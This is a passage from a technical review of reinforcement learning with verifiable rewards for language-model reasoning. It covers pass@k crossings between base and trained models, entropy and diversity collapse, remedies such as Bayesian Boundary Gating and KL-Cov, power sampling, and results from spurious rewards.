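Code is a better check, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in code. Wen and colleagues cite AceReason-Nemotron as a counterexample, because its developers reported a lasting pass@k advantage over the base model on LiveCodeBench. But when Wu and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter version 2,048 attempts at each of 131 LiveCodeBench problems, it solved 83 and its base model solved 84. So guessing cannot explain the crossings in general, although it probably explains part of them on AIME.

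Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why rewarding correct answers should improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of rollouts reason correctly, and that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26, with a standard deviation of about 0.44. In a large group, rollouts with correct reasoning get an average advantage of +1.46, and those with flawed reasoning get −0.36. Training therefore favors correct reasoning even though the verifier checks only the final answer. The argument requires only that correct reasoning lead to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

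In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model came to answer most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of those responses still contained flawed reasoning.

There is also evidence that a model's written reasoning does not always produce its answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model on 40 Reasoning Gym tasks. They cut off its reasoning at different points and measured how much its probability of giving the same final answer changed. On 19 tasks, the reasoning had less influence on the answer after RLVR than before. On 18, the influence was close to zero after training, so the answer was in effect fixed before the reasoning began. In such cases, a judge may approve reasoning that the model did not need to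 reach its answer.

Even if the theory is correct, it describes sharpening, because it explains how correct reasoning that already appears in rollouts becomes more common. The AIME 2025 gap is better evidence for discovery, because the trained model found sound solutions to some problems for which the base model produced none in about a thousand attempts. But the base model could still solve such a problem soundly in as many as 0.3% of attempts, and a training run could easily find and reinforce solutions that appear at that rate.

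### Gains that the totals hide

Another objection is that the crossings are real but result from how training distributes its effort. Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue this in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (June 2026). Suppose a model solves a problem in one of eight rollouts, so its estimated success rate is 1/8. At that rate, the chance that 256 attempts all fail is (7/8)^256, or about 1.4 × 10^−15. Pass@256 is already so close to 1 that further training on that problem can't meaningfully raise it. The slope of pass@k with respect to the success rate p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). For k = 256, the slope falls from 256 at p = 0 to about 4 × 10^−13 at p = 1/8.

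With eight rollouts per problem, only problems with no successes have noticeable room for improvement in pass@256. Yet most updates in a standard run go to problems with at least one success. These updates concentrate probability on the responses the model happens to sample. Because all problems share the same parameters, the updates can also make rare solutions to other problems rarer. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. If they are right, pass@256 would tend to fall even while the model was learning to solve new problems.

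The calculation is imprecise because one success in eight attempts can come from a problem whose true success rate is well below 1/8. A problem with a true rate of 0.5% produces at least one success in about 4% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 is only 72%, which leaves room to improve. Chen and colleagues also ran a version that allows for this uncertainty, and problems with no successes still account for 97% of the potential benefit. More seriously, the calculation treats each problem separately. If practice on easier problems carries over to harder ones, as in the 20-step case, an update on a problem with several successes can widen coverage on harder ones.

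Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 competition problems and tracked its performance on 976 others. The base model had failed 265 of these in all 256 attempts. After two passes, the model in training solved 70 of the 265 at least once. By the end, it solved only 38 of them, and it could no longer solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could. Averaged over Minerva and OlympiadBench, accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% during the last 15 passes, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

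Not all of the 38 gains are real, since a second round of sampling from the unchanged base model would also have solved some of the 265 problems. Chen and colleagues calculated that if a problem's success rate has not changed, each success is about equally likely to occur in either round, so the probability that all c successes occur in the second is roughly (1/2)^c. That is 50% for one success and about 3% for five. Of the 38 gains, 21 rested on a single correct response and only 3 on five or more. Of the 152 losses, 32 involved problems that the base model had solved at least five times. The losses are therefore much better established than the gains. At some point in training, 11 of the 265 problems reached five or more correct responses, so a few probably did become easier, but so few problems are weak evidence for a general claim about discovery.

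Chen and colleagues then changed which problems the model was trained on. When they updated it only on problems whose eight rollouts had all failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. When they trained only on problems with more successes, pass@256 tended to fall, and the decline grew with the number of successes. This is good evidence that the usual loss of coverage comes from the choice of problems used for updates, and that reinforcement learning does not have to cause it.

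It is less clear that the model discovered anything. Standard GRPO makes no update on groups where every rollout is wrong, but this variant gives each wrong rollout a reward of −1. Each update therefore makes the sampled wrong answers less likely and shifts their probability to other responses the model might have written.

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 95% of the time, other wrong answers 4.9% of the time and the correct answer 0.1% of the time. Its pass@256 is about 23%. If training lowers the most common wrong answer to 50% and the other answers keep their relative proportions, the correct answer rises to 1% and pass@256 to 92%. The model now usually solves the problem within 256 attempts, where before it usually failed, even though it never saw a correct solution in training. In this example, training made a rare existing strategy more common by reducing a frequent mistake. Training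 could also lead to discovery indirectly, if the freed probability goes to steps that the model then combines in new ways, but a rise in pass@256 would not show which had happened.

Chen and colleagues' full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, is less extreme because it still reinforces some correct rollouts. For each problem, it starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then updates on the eight rollouts. It weights the problem by how much a higher success rate is expected to improve pass@16. Problems with no successes get about 67% of the weight, those with one success get 23%, and those with two or three share the rest. Problems with four or more get none. The table shows pass@256 in percent. REINFORCE is a basic reinforcement learning algorithm that updates on all problems.

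| Benchmark | Base model | REINFORCE | Bayesian Boundary Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
| Minerva | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

The method prevents the loss of coverage while keeping most of the gain in accuracy. On OlympiadBench, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO. But the method hardly expands coverage beyond the base model's. The 10-point gain on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30 and comes from a single training run.

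### How to read a crossing

If the base model's pass@k curve crosses above the trained model's by more than chance allows, training must have lowered the success rate on some problems. Otherwise, the trained model's pass@k would be at least as high as the base model's at every k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) extends this kind of reasoning with a limit on how many times two pass@k curves can cross. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the drop to problems at the edge of the base model's ability, where a small group of rollouts often misses the rare correct answer and the policy converges on a wrong one.

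The pass@k curves of the base and trained models can cross even when training has produced new abilities. On a hypothetical benchmark of 100 problems, the base model solves 60 problems half the time, another 20 problems 2% of the time, and the last 20 never. Training raises the success rate on the first 60 to 90%, lowers it to zero on the next 20, and raises it to 50% on 10 of the last 20. Accuracy rises from about 30% to 59%, while pass@256 falls from about 80% to 70%. The curves cross, although the trained model can solve ten problems that the base model never solved. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) interprets a crossing as a sign that training has redistributed probability across problems, not that the base model limits what training can achieve.

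The result is just as ambiguous when the base model doesn't overtake the trained model. The trained model may stay ahead because it has learned something new, or because the base model had too few attempts.

Results also depend on the model and the benchmark. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on several kinds of reasoning problems. On AIME 2024, the base model overtook the trained one with enough attempts at 7 billion parameters, but not at 32 billion. On Zebra puzzles, which involve working out who owns what from a list of clues, both trained models solved more than their base models even with many attempts. The researchers suggest that such puzzles are rarer in pretraining data than mathematics and code, which leaves more to learn. Model size alone does not determine the result, since Yue and colleagues found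 that the base model did overtake DAPO-32B on AIME, and DAPO-32B was trained from the same 32-billion-parameter model.

The rule for accepting answers can affect a model's measured score more than the training does. Wu and colleagues measured a pass@256 of 63.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on Minerva, while Chen and colleagues measured 80.9% with the same number of samples and the same temperature. Their results for this model on three other benchmarks were within about 3 points of each other. Minerva has many free-form answers, and Chen and colleagues accepted a response if any of its boxed answers was correct, so a more lenient rule likely explains much of the difference. The gap of almost 18 points is about twice the 9-point lead that Yue and colleagues found on the same benchmark. Better formatting can be mistaken for discovery when the rule is strict, while a lenient rule can give the base model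 credit for answers it did not settle on.

Finally, differences on small benchmarks can easily be due to chance. With 8,192 attempts per problem on AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues measured 93.3% for a base model and 83.3% for an earlier version of ProRL. The 10-point lead comes from three problems that only the base model solved. If training had changed nothing, each such problem would be equally likely to be solved by either model alone, so all three would favor the base model one time in eight. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* provides a statistical test for crossings that compares the two models on the same problems and accounts for the dependence between neighboring points on a pass@k curve. Most published crossings are reported without such a test, so the larger question-by-question counts are better evidence than the AIME curves.

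## Why does training reduce entropy and diversity?

A verifiable reward gives every correct method the same score, but during training the model still tends to settle on one method per problem. This happens mainly because the algorithm reinforces the responses it samples, and it samples likely methods more often than rare ones. A rare method can fade even though it works, and the model then stops solving problems that only this method solves. In at least one type of puzzle, however, the trained model can often still complete a method it has stopped using if it is given the first move.

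### Two correct methods and one winner

In the earlier example, a model has to find the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5. It can look for the cycle in the remainders, or it can square 7 first. Since 49 is one less than a multiple of 5, 49^50 leaves the same remainder as (−1)^50, which is 1. Suppose the policy uses the cycle method 20% of the time, the squaring method 10% of the time, and a wrong method the other 70%. To keep the arithmetic simple, we treat each method as a single response with its own logit, the score that the softmax function turns into a probability.

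The average reward is 0.3. Without division by the standard deviation, each correct method has an advantage of +0.7 and the wrong one has −0.3. The plain policy gradient changes a response's logit by the step size times the response's probability times its advantage. With a step size of 1, the cycle method's logit rises by 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the squaring method's rises by 0.07. The two methods have the same advantage, but the model samples the cycle method twice as often, so training reinforces it twice as often. After this step, the cycle method is about 2.15 times as likely as the squaring method, up from 2 times.

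The natural policy gradient measures a step by how much it changes the distribution, not by how much it changes the parameters. This removes the probability from the formula, so a logit changes by the step size times the advantage. Both correct methods gain 0.7, and the cycle method stays exactly twice as likely as the other. The table follows both versions with very small steps:

| Success rate | Cycle method, plain gradient | Squaring method, plain gradient | Cycle method, natural gradient | Squaring method, natural gradient |
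|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 35.5% | 14.5% | 33.3% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 75.1% | 14.9% | 60% | 30% |
| 99% | 92.5% | 6.5% | 66% | 33% |

Under the plain gradient, the squaring method becomes more common at first, because both correct methods gain probability from the wrong one. Once the wrong method has little probability left, the squaring method starts losing probability to the cycle method. At a success rate of 99.9%, the cycle method is 43 times as likely as the squaring method. Diversity therefore falls most over the last few points of accuracy, which fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the number of solvable problems can rise and then fall within one run. The natural gradient instead approaches the filtered model, which keeps the base model's mix of correct responses.

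GRPO uses the plain gradient, but it adjusts network parameters that all responses share, so the example shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

A real run also estimates the gradient from a few rollouts, which makes this drift partly random. If the squaring method has a probability of 10%, 43% of groups of eight rollouts don't contain it. Suppose one such group contains two uses of the cycle method and six wrong answers. With the same step size, the cycle method's logit rises by 0.19 and the squaring method's doesn't change, so the cycle method goes from 2 to 2.4 times as likely as the squaring method. Other groups favor the squaring method, but these random shifts don't simply cancel out, because the plain gradient widens any existing lead. Two methods that start at 15% each would stay equal under the exact gradient. With groups of eight, about three quarters of the groups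 contain more of one method than the other, so one soon gets ahead. Once a method is too rare to appear in most groups, it gets almost no further reinforcement, and overtraining on problems the model already solves gives it more time to disappear.

### Which updates lower entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed mathematically in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* that one small update to a softmax policy lowers entropy by approximately the covariance between each option's log probability and the change in its logit. Entropy therefore falls when the update mostly raises the logits of options that were already likely, and rises when it mostly raises those of rare options.

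In the example with two methods, entropy starts at 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms; one bit is 0.69 nats). The most likely response is wrong at first, so the covariance is negative and entropy rises to 0.99 nats at a success rate of 50%. It then falls to 0.30 nats at a success rate of 99%, compared with 0.69 under the natural gradient. Some of the loss comes from removing wrong answers, and the rest from one correct method displacing the other.

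To test the formula, Cui and colleagues ran GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter base model and treated each whole response as one option. The covariance stayed positive throughout training and closely followed the fall in entropy. It was larger on easy prompts, where the model's likely responses are usually right. A few tokens seem to matter far more than the rest. At the first training step, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

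The covariance predicts changes in entropy much less accurately for individual tokens. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the measured change in entropy at each token position in three models and found almost no correlation (0.05 at most). The paper's own formula had a correlation of about 0.4. This formula depends on whether a token's probability is above or below e^(−H), where H is the entropy at that position. Rewarding a token lowers entropy if its probability is above this threshold and raises entropy if it is below, and penalizing a token has the opposite effect.

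In the example with two correct methods, the threshold starts at 45%. At that point, rewarding either correct method or penalizing the wrong one raises entropy. When the success rate reaches 90%, the threshold is 48% and the cycle method's probability is 75%, so rewarding that method now lowers entropy. Penalizing the wrong method, whose probability has fallen to 10%, also lowers entropy.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, found that rewards for correct responses cause most of the entropy loss. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B once using only tokens with advantages of zero or more, and once using only tokens with advantages of zero or less. Entropy ended at 0.015 in the first run and 0.88 in the second, compared with 0.018 for ordinary GRPO, which uses both kinds of token. Because most sampled tokens are already likely,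 rewards mainly raise the probability of likely tokens and penalties mainly lower it.

### Does better performance require lower entropy?

Cui and colleagues also proposed an empirical law that connects entropy to performance:

R = −a exp(H) + b

In the law R = −a exp(H) + b, R is the score on validation problems, H is the average entropy per token on the training prompts, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and data. The term exp(H) can be read as the effective number of options the model has at each token. Its minimum is 1, when the model is certain, so the score can't rise above b − a. If the law holds, training raises the score by reducing entropy, and the score stops improving when entropy reaches zero.

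The law fits a wide range of runs. Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and code. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. Three different algorithms gave the same curve. Using only the first 36 steps, Cui and colleagues also predicted the scores for the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. This is better evidence for the law than the fit itself, because a simple formula can easily fit any two quantities that level off on the same schedule.

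But a curve that predicts the results of one training recipe may not hold for others. Jin and colleagues added an entropy bonus that applies only when entropy falls below its value before training. Entropy dropped at first, then recovered and fluctuated around that value. Accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose, even though the curve predicts almost no gain at constant entropy. It ended at 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary GRPO.

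The relation also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues calculated rank correlations between entropy and accuracy, which would be strongly negative if the law held everywhere. The correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench's programming problems, but +0.42 on AIME 2024 and +0.63 on an instruction-following test. On the other four mathematics benchmarks it was between −0.15 and +0.09. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for one method, which drove entropy close to zero early in training but still produced a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 71% on MATH-500.

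Cui and colleagues doubt that the law is universal, and it did not hold in their experiments with a method called KL-Cov. They reasoned that if a few high-covariance tokens cause most of the drop in entropy, restraining only those tokens should prevent it. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to between 0.02% and 0.2% of tokens, to keep their probabilities close to those under the policy that produced the rollouts. Entropy stayed more than ten times higher than in ordinary GRPO. For Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.8% with GRPO to 52.2% with KL-Cov, and accuracy on AIME 2025 nearly doubled, from 16.2% to 30.8%. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was only 2 points.

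The law thus describes training without any intervention to maintain entropy. The trained model may plateau in such a run because it has stopped sampling alternatives, so the plateau isn't good evidence that it has exhausted what the base model could do. Cui and colleagues also attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy, not to an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning.

### Token entropy and the number of strategies

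Average token entropy is a poor measure of how many strategies a model uses. Suppose a model writes 200-token solutions and chooses between two methods with equal probability at the first token, and every later token is fully determined by that choice. Its average entropy is 0.69/200, or about 0.0035 nats per token. A second model always uses the same method but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every tenth token, so its average entropy is twenty times higher.

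Yue and colleagues tested whether lost entropy explains lost coverage. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lost entropy can explain only part of the lost coverage.

The likely reason is that temperature affects every token equally. Suppose the trained model picks a rare opening 0.1% of the time and then has to get 20 steps right, each with a probability of 99%. If every choice is between two options, doubling the temperature changes the odds at each one to their square root. The model then picks the rare opening 3.1% of the time, but its chance of getting all 20 later steps right falls from 82% to 15%.

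### Breadth lost at the first move

This explanation assumes that training stops the model from starting some solutions that it could still complete. Zhou and Li (2026) tested this directly in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, using Countdown, a puzzle about combining three or four given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, a solution might begin by multiplying 4 by 7 or by subtracting another number from 9. A program can list every valid solution, so they could measure what share a model finds. They also sorted the solutions by their first number and operation, such as "4 ×".

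They trained a purely pretrained 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO and sampled 320 responses to each of 150 new puzzles. All figures are percentages:

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Share of valid solutions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| Step 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| Step 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| Step 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |

Diversity first tripled and then, after step 50, fell by two thirds. The final model still found slightly more solutions than the base model, but that comparison is less informative than the decline, because fewer than 3% of the base model's responses had a valid format. On the 58 puzzles that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, the share of valid solutions it found fell from 56% to 29%, so harder puzzles dropping out can't explain the decline.

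To locate the loss, Zhou and Li measured how likely the model was to write 1,530 valid solutions, all written by the program, at steps 25 and 275. For tokens before the first operation, the average log probability fell by 4.50 nats between those steps, making each token about 90 times less likely on average. For tokens after the first operation, it fell by only 0.28 nats. A second model, trained with GRPO from a fine-tuned start, showed the same pattern, with drops of 8.08 and 0.71 nats. Part of the early drop could come from a change in how the model introduces its answer, but the largest fall was on the first number, which helps determine the route.

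The researchers then supplied the opening of the solution themselves. After a neutral introduction, the final model completed a solution from a chosen family 1.8% of the time. After an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *", it did so 21.2% of the time, compared with about 7% if the remaining operations were chosen at random. The step-50 model reached 11.3% with the same help, so the ability to finish a solution had improved while the range of openings had shrunk.

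The most direct evidence comes from 28 openings that the model used at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When given these openings, the model completed 48% of the solutions at step 50 and 53% at step 275. The difference could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that the model forgot how to complete these solutions.

Countdown is an easy case because only six to ten tokens remain after the opening, so Zhou and Li also examined ordinary mathematics. They used the first calculation in a response as a stand-in for the opening. After RLVR, the entropy of that first calculation was 30% lower in a 7-billion-parameter model and 41% lower in a 14-billion-parameter one, while pass@64 hardly changed. In one grade-school problem, a person drops 5 cookies, has 110 left, and had baked 15 more than planned. The base model worked backward from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct responses.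 The trained model also solved the problem but never worked backward in 64 attempts.

When trained models were given a first calculation that only the base model had used, they finished correctly 85% of the time on grade-school problems and 71% on MATH-500. The trained models can still complete most solutions that begin this way, although longer solutions leave more room for later mistakes.

The narrowing isn't inevitable. OLMo-3 went through two stages of fine-tuning before RLVR. During RLVR, its accuracy rose from 50.8% to 61.3% and its pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%, while the entropy of its first calculation fell only from 1.27 to 1.14 nats.

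### When a run collapses

Narrowing can also precede a collapse in accuracy. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained models from the Qwen and Phi families with five common recipes, two of which penalized moving away from the reference model. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose at first, then dropped abruptly under all five recipes.

Huang and colleagues define a strategy by how training on one response affects others. For each response, they compute the direction in parameter space that would make it more likely. Two responses belong to the same strategy if making one more likely also makes the other more likely, and if updates on all the other responses affect both similarly. This definition roughly matches human categories, even though it doesn't refer to mathematical content. When another language model sorted correct solutions to MATH-500 problems by method,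 solutions that shared a method reinforced each other much more strongly than those that didn't.

They then prove that, under certain assumptions about step size and response length, training concentrates nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy. They also prove that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to achieve good accuracy across a test set. They argue that the concentration eventually conflicts with this requirement and accuracy collapses.

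The first theorem agrees with the two-method example, but the argument that having only one strategy leads to failure is less convincing, because a policy that always uses the cycle method has only one strategy for that problem and is always right. Huang and colleagues also note that the conditions of their second theorem don't hold on multiple-choice questions, where concentration doesn't necessarily cause a collapse.

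Preserving entropy doesn't guarantee stable training. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports a run using Clip-Cov, another of Cui and colleagues' methods for preserving entropy, in which accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Meanwhile, responses grew until they hit the length limit, and the share with a properly marked answer fell from 95% to 1%.

### Which remedies keep old strategies, and which add new ones?

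If reinforcing likely responses causes the narrowing, then weakening that reinforcement should preserve diversity. Jin and colleagues tested several ways of doing this with the same model and training data. The table shows average accuracy and pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks, in percent, and entropy in nats:

| Training | Entropy | Accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 20.4 | 68.4 |
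| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Rewards for correct responses only | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Penalties for wrong responses only | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Wider lower clipping limit | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |

The runs that kept more entropy solved more problems within 64 attempts, at nearly the same accuracy. This supports the proposed mechanism but doesn't show that the models discovered anything, because the base model often needs hundreds of attempts to catch up. The averages also give the two small AIME sets a lot of weight. Ordinary GRPO solved seven more problems than the base model on AIME 2025 but fewer on MATH-500, Minerva and AMC 2023, another competition set.

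Training only on penalties achieved about 22 of GRPO's 25 points of improvement in accuracy without directly reinforcing any correct responses. In this case, most of the gain can come from making common mistakes rarer. Penalty-only training mainly preserves old strategies, and it does so only partly. In the two-method example, penalizing the wrong method still raises the cycle method's logit twice as much as the squaring method's. It does stop either correct method from gaining a lead by chance, because it no longer matters which one appears in a group. However, on the instruction-following test, pass@64 fell from 80% to 62%, compared with 70% for ordinary GRPO.

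Clipping limits affect entropy through rare tokens. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that entropy rises when training removes the upper limit and falls when it removes the lower one. *DAPO* showed that the upper limit restricts how much training can raise the probability of rare tokens in correct responses, and Hao and colleagues point out that the lower limit restricts how much training can lower their probability in wrong ones. Raising the upper limit helps training reinforce an unusual step that succeeds, but the step must first appear in a rollout, so this mostly preserves and amplifies what the model can already do.

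Another approach is to train for pass@k instead of accuracy. This multiplies a problem's ordinary gradient by k(1 − p)^(k−1), the slope of pass@k from the overtraining calculation. With k = 8, this factor is 0.66 at a success rate of 30%, 0.06 at 50%, and less than one in a million at 90%. Within a single problem, training follows the same path as before but nearly stops partway. In the two-method example, it would stop with the cycle method about 2.5 times as likely as the squaring method, instead of 14 times. The objective preserves the rarer method by slowing training, without favoring that method. This fits the results of Bayesian Boundary Gating, which mostly kept pass@256 near the base model's level. A pass@k objective could add new strategies only indirectly, by shifting training toward problems the model rarely solves.

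Rewarding uncertainty has given mixed results. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds a term based on entropy to each token's advantage and reports gains in pass@k even at very large k. But Hao and colleagues found that such methods can make entropy collapse faster once it has started to fall, because they enlarge the updates at the positions where entropy changes most. In Jin and colleagues' comparison, the *Reasoning with Exploration* method ended with slightly less entropy than ordinary GRPO and about the same pass@64.

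The remaining remedies work on strategies directly. *The Model Knows Another Way* (Cui, Long and colleagues, 2026) grouped a fine-tuned model's responses by its internal activations and found five strategies that a short instruction could reliably bring out. On any one problem, the model mostly used a single strategy. When all its first attempts failed, switching to the best alternative solved more problems than making the same number of attempts with the usual strategy. Picking the best of several alternatives somewhat exaggerates this advantage, but the result shows that repeated failures on a problem can come from a poor choice among methods the model can already use.

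They also tracked the strategies during ordinary training. The model began to use some of them without being told to, but for others, the instructions stopped working before the model had adopted the strategy. Zhou and Li similarly found that on Countdown, asking the final model for a different method raised the share of solutions it found only from 11.1% to 12.5%, although supplying an opening worked well. An instruction may fail to bring out a method that the model can still execute.

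Cui, Long and colleagues' training method divides the rollouts for each problem between the plain prompt and five strategy prompts, favoring prompts likely to produce a mix of right and wrong answers. It then trains the model to give the successful responses without the strategy prompts. This recovered 26% of the problems that the model had initially failed, compared with 17% for GRPO, but GRPO was a weak baseline here because it raised average accuracy by less than one point. The strategies all come from the starting model, so the method makes existing strategies available on more problems. The model can still learn a new rule for when to use a strategy it already had.

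Huang and colleagues' remedy, Mesh Learning, may go further. For each training problem, a stronger outside model suggests four methods without working through them. The model being trained tries all four, and a penalty keeps any one method from growing much faster than the rest. Qwen3-4B trained this way scored 56.7% on AIME 2026, compared with 43.3% for the best of the other recipes. GRPO did not improve when given the suggestions alone, also scoring 43.3%, so the balancing seems essential. But because the suggestions came from a stronger model, the gain could come from methods that ordinary training would have lost, or from methods that the smaller model would hardly ever have tried by itself.

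## Can other methods produce the same gains?

On one much-studied model, several methods that supply little or no information about correct answers produce 50% to 90% of RLVR's gain. This is evidence that RLVR sharpens existing strategies, because a model can't learn new mathematics from a signal that contains no mathematical information. But on newer models, harder problems and other model families, these methods often gain much less than RLVR does.

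The model is Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the benchmark is MATH-500. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, changed only how they sampled from the model. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained it with random or deliberately wrong rewards. Karan and Du took their GRPO baseline from Shao and colleagues' code, so the results fit in one table:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Share of RLVR's gain |
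|---|---|---|
| None | 49–50 | – |
| Reward for any answer in the right format | 63.2 | 47% |
| Forced opening, "Let's solve this using Python" | 64.4 | 52% |
| Low sampling temperature | 69.0 | 67% |
| Random rewards | 70.8 | 74% |
| Rewards for wrong answers | 73.5 | 83% |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 87% |
| Correct rewards on a single problem | 75.4 | 89% |
| RLVR | 78.5 | 100% |

A low temperature and a fixed opening sentence each close at least half the gap between the base model and the RL-trained model, though neither can teach a model mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post on further experiments, Shao and colleagues report a gain of 19.4 points even from a prompt unrelated to the task.

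The starting score of 49% therefore understates what the model can do. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces part of the problem to the chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply. Pretraining had not prepared the model for this markup, and its accuracy drops sharply when the prompt includes it. Much of the apparent gain from training only returns the model to the score it gets without the template. Another method can match most of RLVR's gain here by fixing the bad setup, so such a match is weak evidence about what else RLVR taught the model.

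### Sampling from a sharper distribution

Karan and Du reasoned that if RLVR only sharpens the base model's distribution, they should be able to define a sharper distribution and sample from it directly. Their method, which uses no training or verifier, raises the probability of each complete response to a power, alpha, and renormalizes. When alpha is 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

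Lowering the temperature applies the same power to each next token that power sampling applies to the whole response, and the two methods can favor opposite approaches. Suppose that on the problem about 7^100, the base model starts looking for a cycle 40% of the time and then always writes the same correct solution. The other 60% of the time it starts multiplying and makes one of three slips, each with an overall probability of 20%. At a temperature of 1/4, the two openings have weights of 0.4^4 and 0.6^4, so the model looks for the cycle only 16% of the time. With power sampling, the correct response has a weight of 0.4^4 and the three wrong ones have a total weight of 3 × 0.2^4, so the model looks for the cycle 84% of the time.

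Power sampling helps when correct solutions resemble each other and mistakes vary. If the 60% were all the same mistake, power sampling would make it more common, while RLVR would make it rarer.

Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The algorithm picks a random position, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps the old or the new version with a probability that depends on how likely each is under the base model. After ten such rewrites, the model adds another block. For responses of about 680 tokens, this takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The multiplier grows in proportion to length, so it would be almost 90 for responses ten times as long. *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches comparable accuracy 7 to 40 times faster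 with a different algorithm, so the extra computation is not a basic obstacle.

On MATH-500, GRPO scored 9.5 points higher than low-temperature sampling, and power sampling scored 5.8 points higher. Power sampling also kept the base model's diversity, matching its pass@k at large k. On programming problems, power sampling beat GRPO by 3.6 points, but the GRPO model had been trained only on mathematics. Karan and Du's third model, Phi-3.5-mini, is a poor comparison because GRPO raised its MATH-500 accuracy by less than a point.

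The method has done much worse on newer models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested it on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, using ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 as the baseline. On MATH-500, the method recovered 18% to 27% of RLVR's gain. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it gave the two Qwen models no consistent improvement, and the RLVR models stayed 6 to 14 points ahead. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 7% to 13%.

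The algorithm may be at fault, since ten proposals per block may be too few for long responses. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) argues that it converges slowly because it uses most proposals on positions where the model has no real choice. The target distribution may also be wrong for hard problems. It favors likely responses, and repetitive text is likely because it is easy to predict. It also works against long reasoning, because every added token lowers a response's total probability. Power sampling seems to have come close to RLVR where training had changed the responses least. On MATH-500, Karan and Du's GRPO model wrote 671 tokens per response, only slightly more than the base model's 600. On AIME, the RLVR version of Qwen3-4B wrote 6,504, twice as many as its base model.

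### Rewards from a coin toss

Shao and colleagues replaced the verifier with a coin toss, which gave each response a 50% chance of reward regardless of its content. In another run, they rewarded only responses that matched a wrong answer the model often gave. Both runs greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Llama and OLMo-2 models mostly showed little change or got worse with these rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model's training data, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better, even for Qwen.

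Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already tended to reason in code. In 65% of its responses, it wrote Python code, which it could not run, and then predicted the output. About 61% of those responses were correct, compared with at most 35% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to over 95%. Forcing other models to start with Python often lowered their accuracy, from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example.

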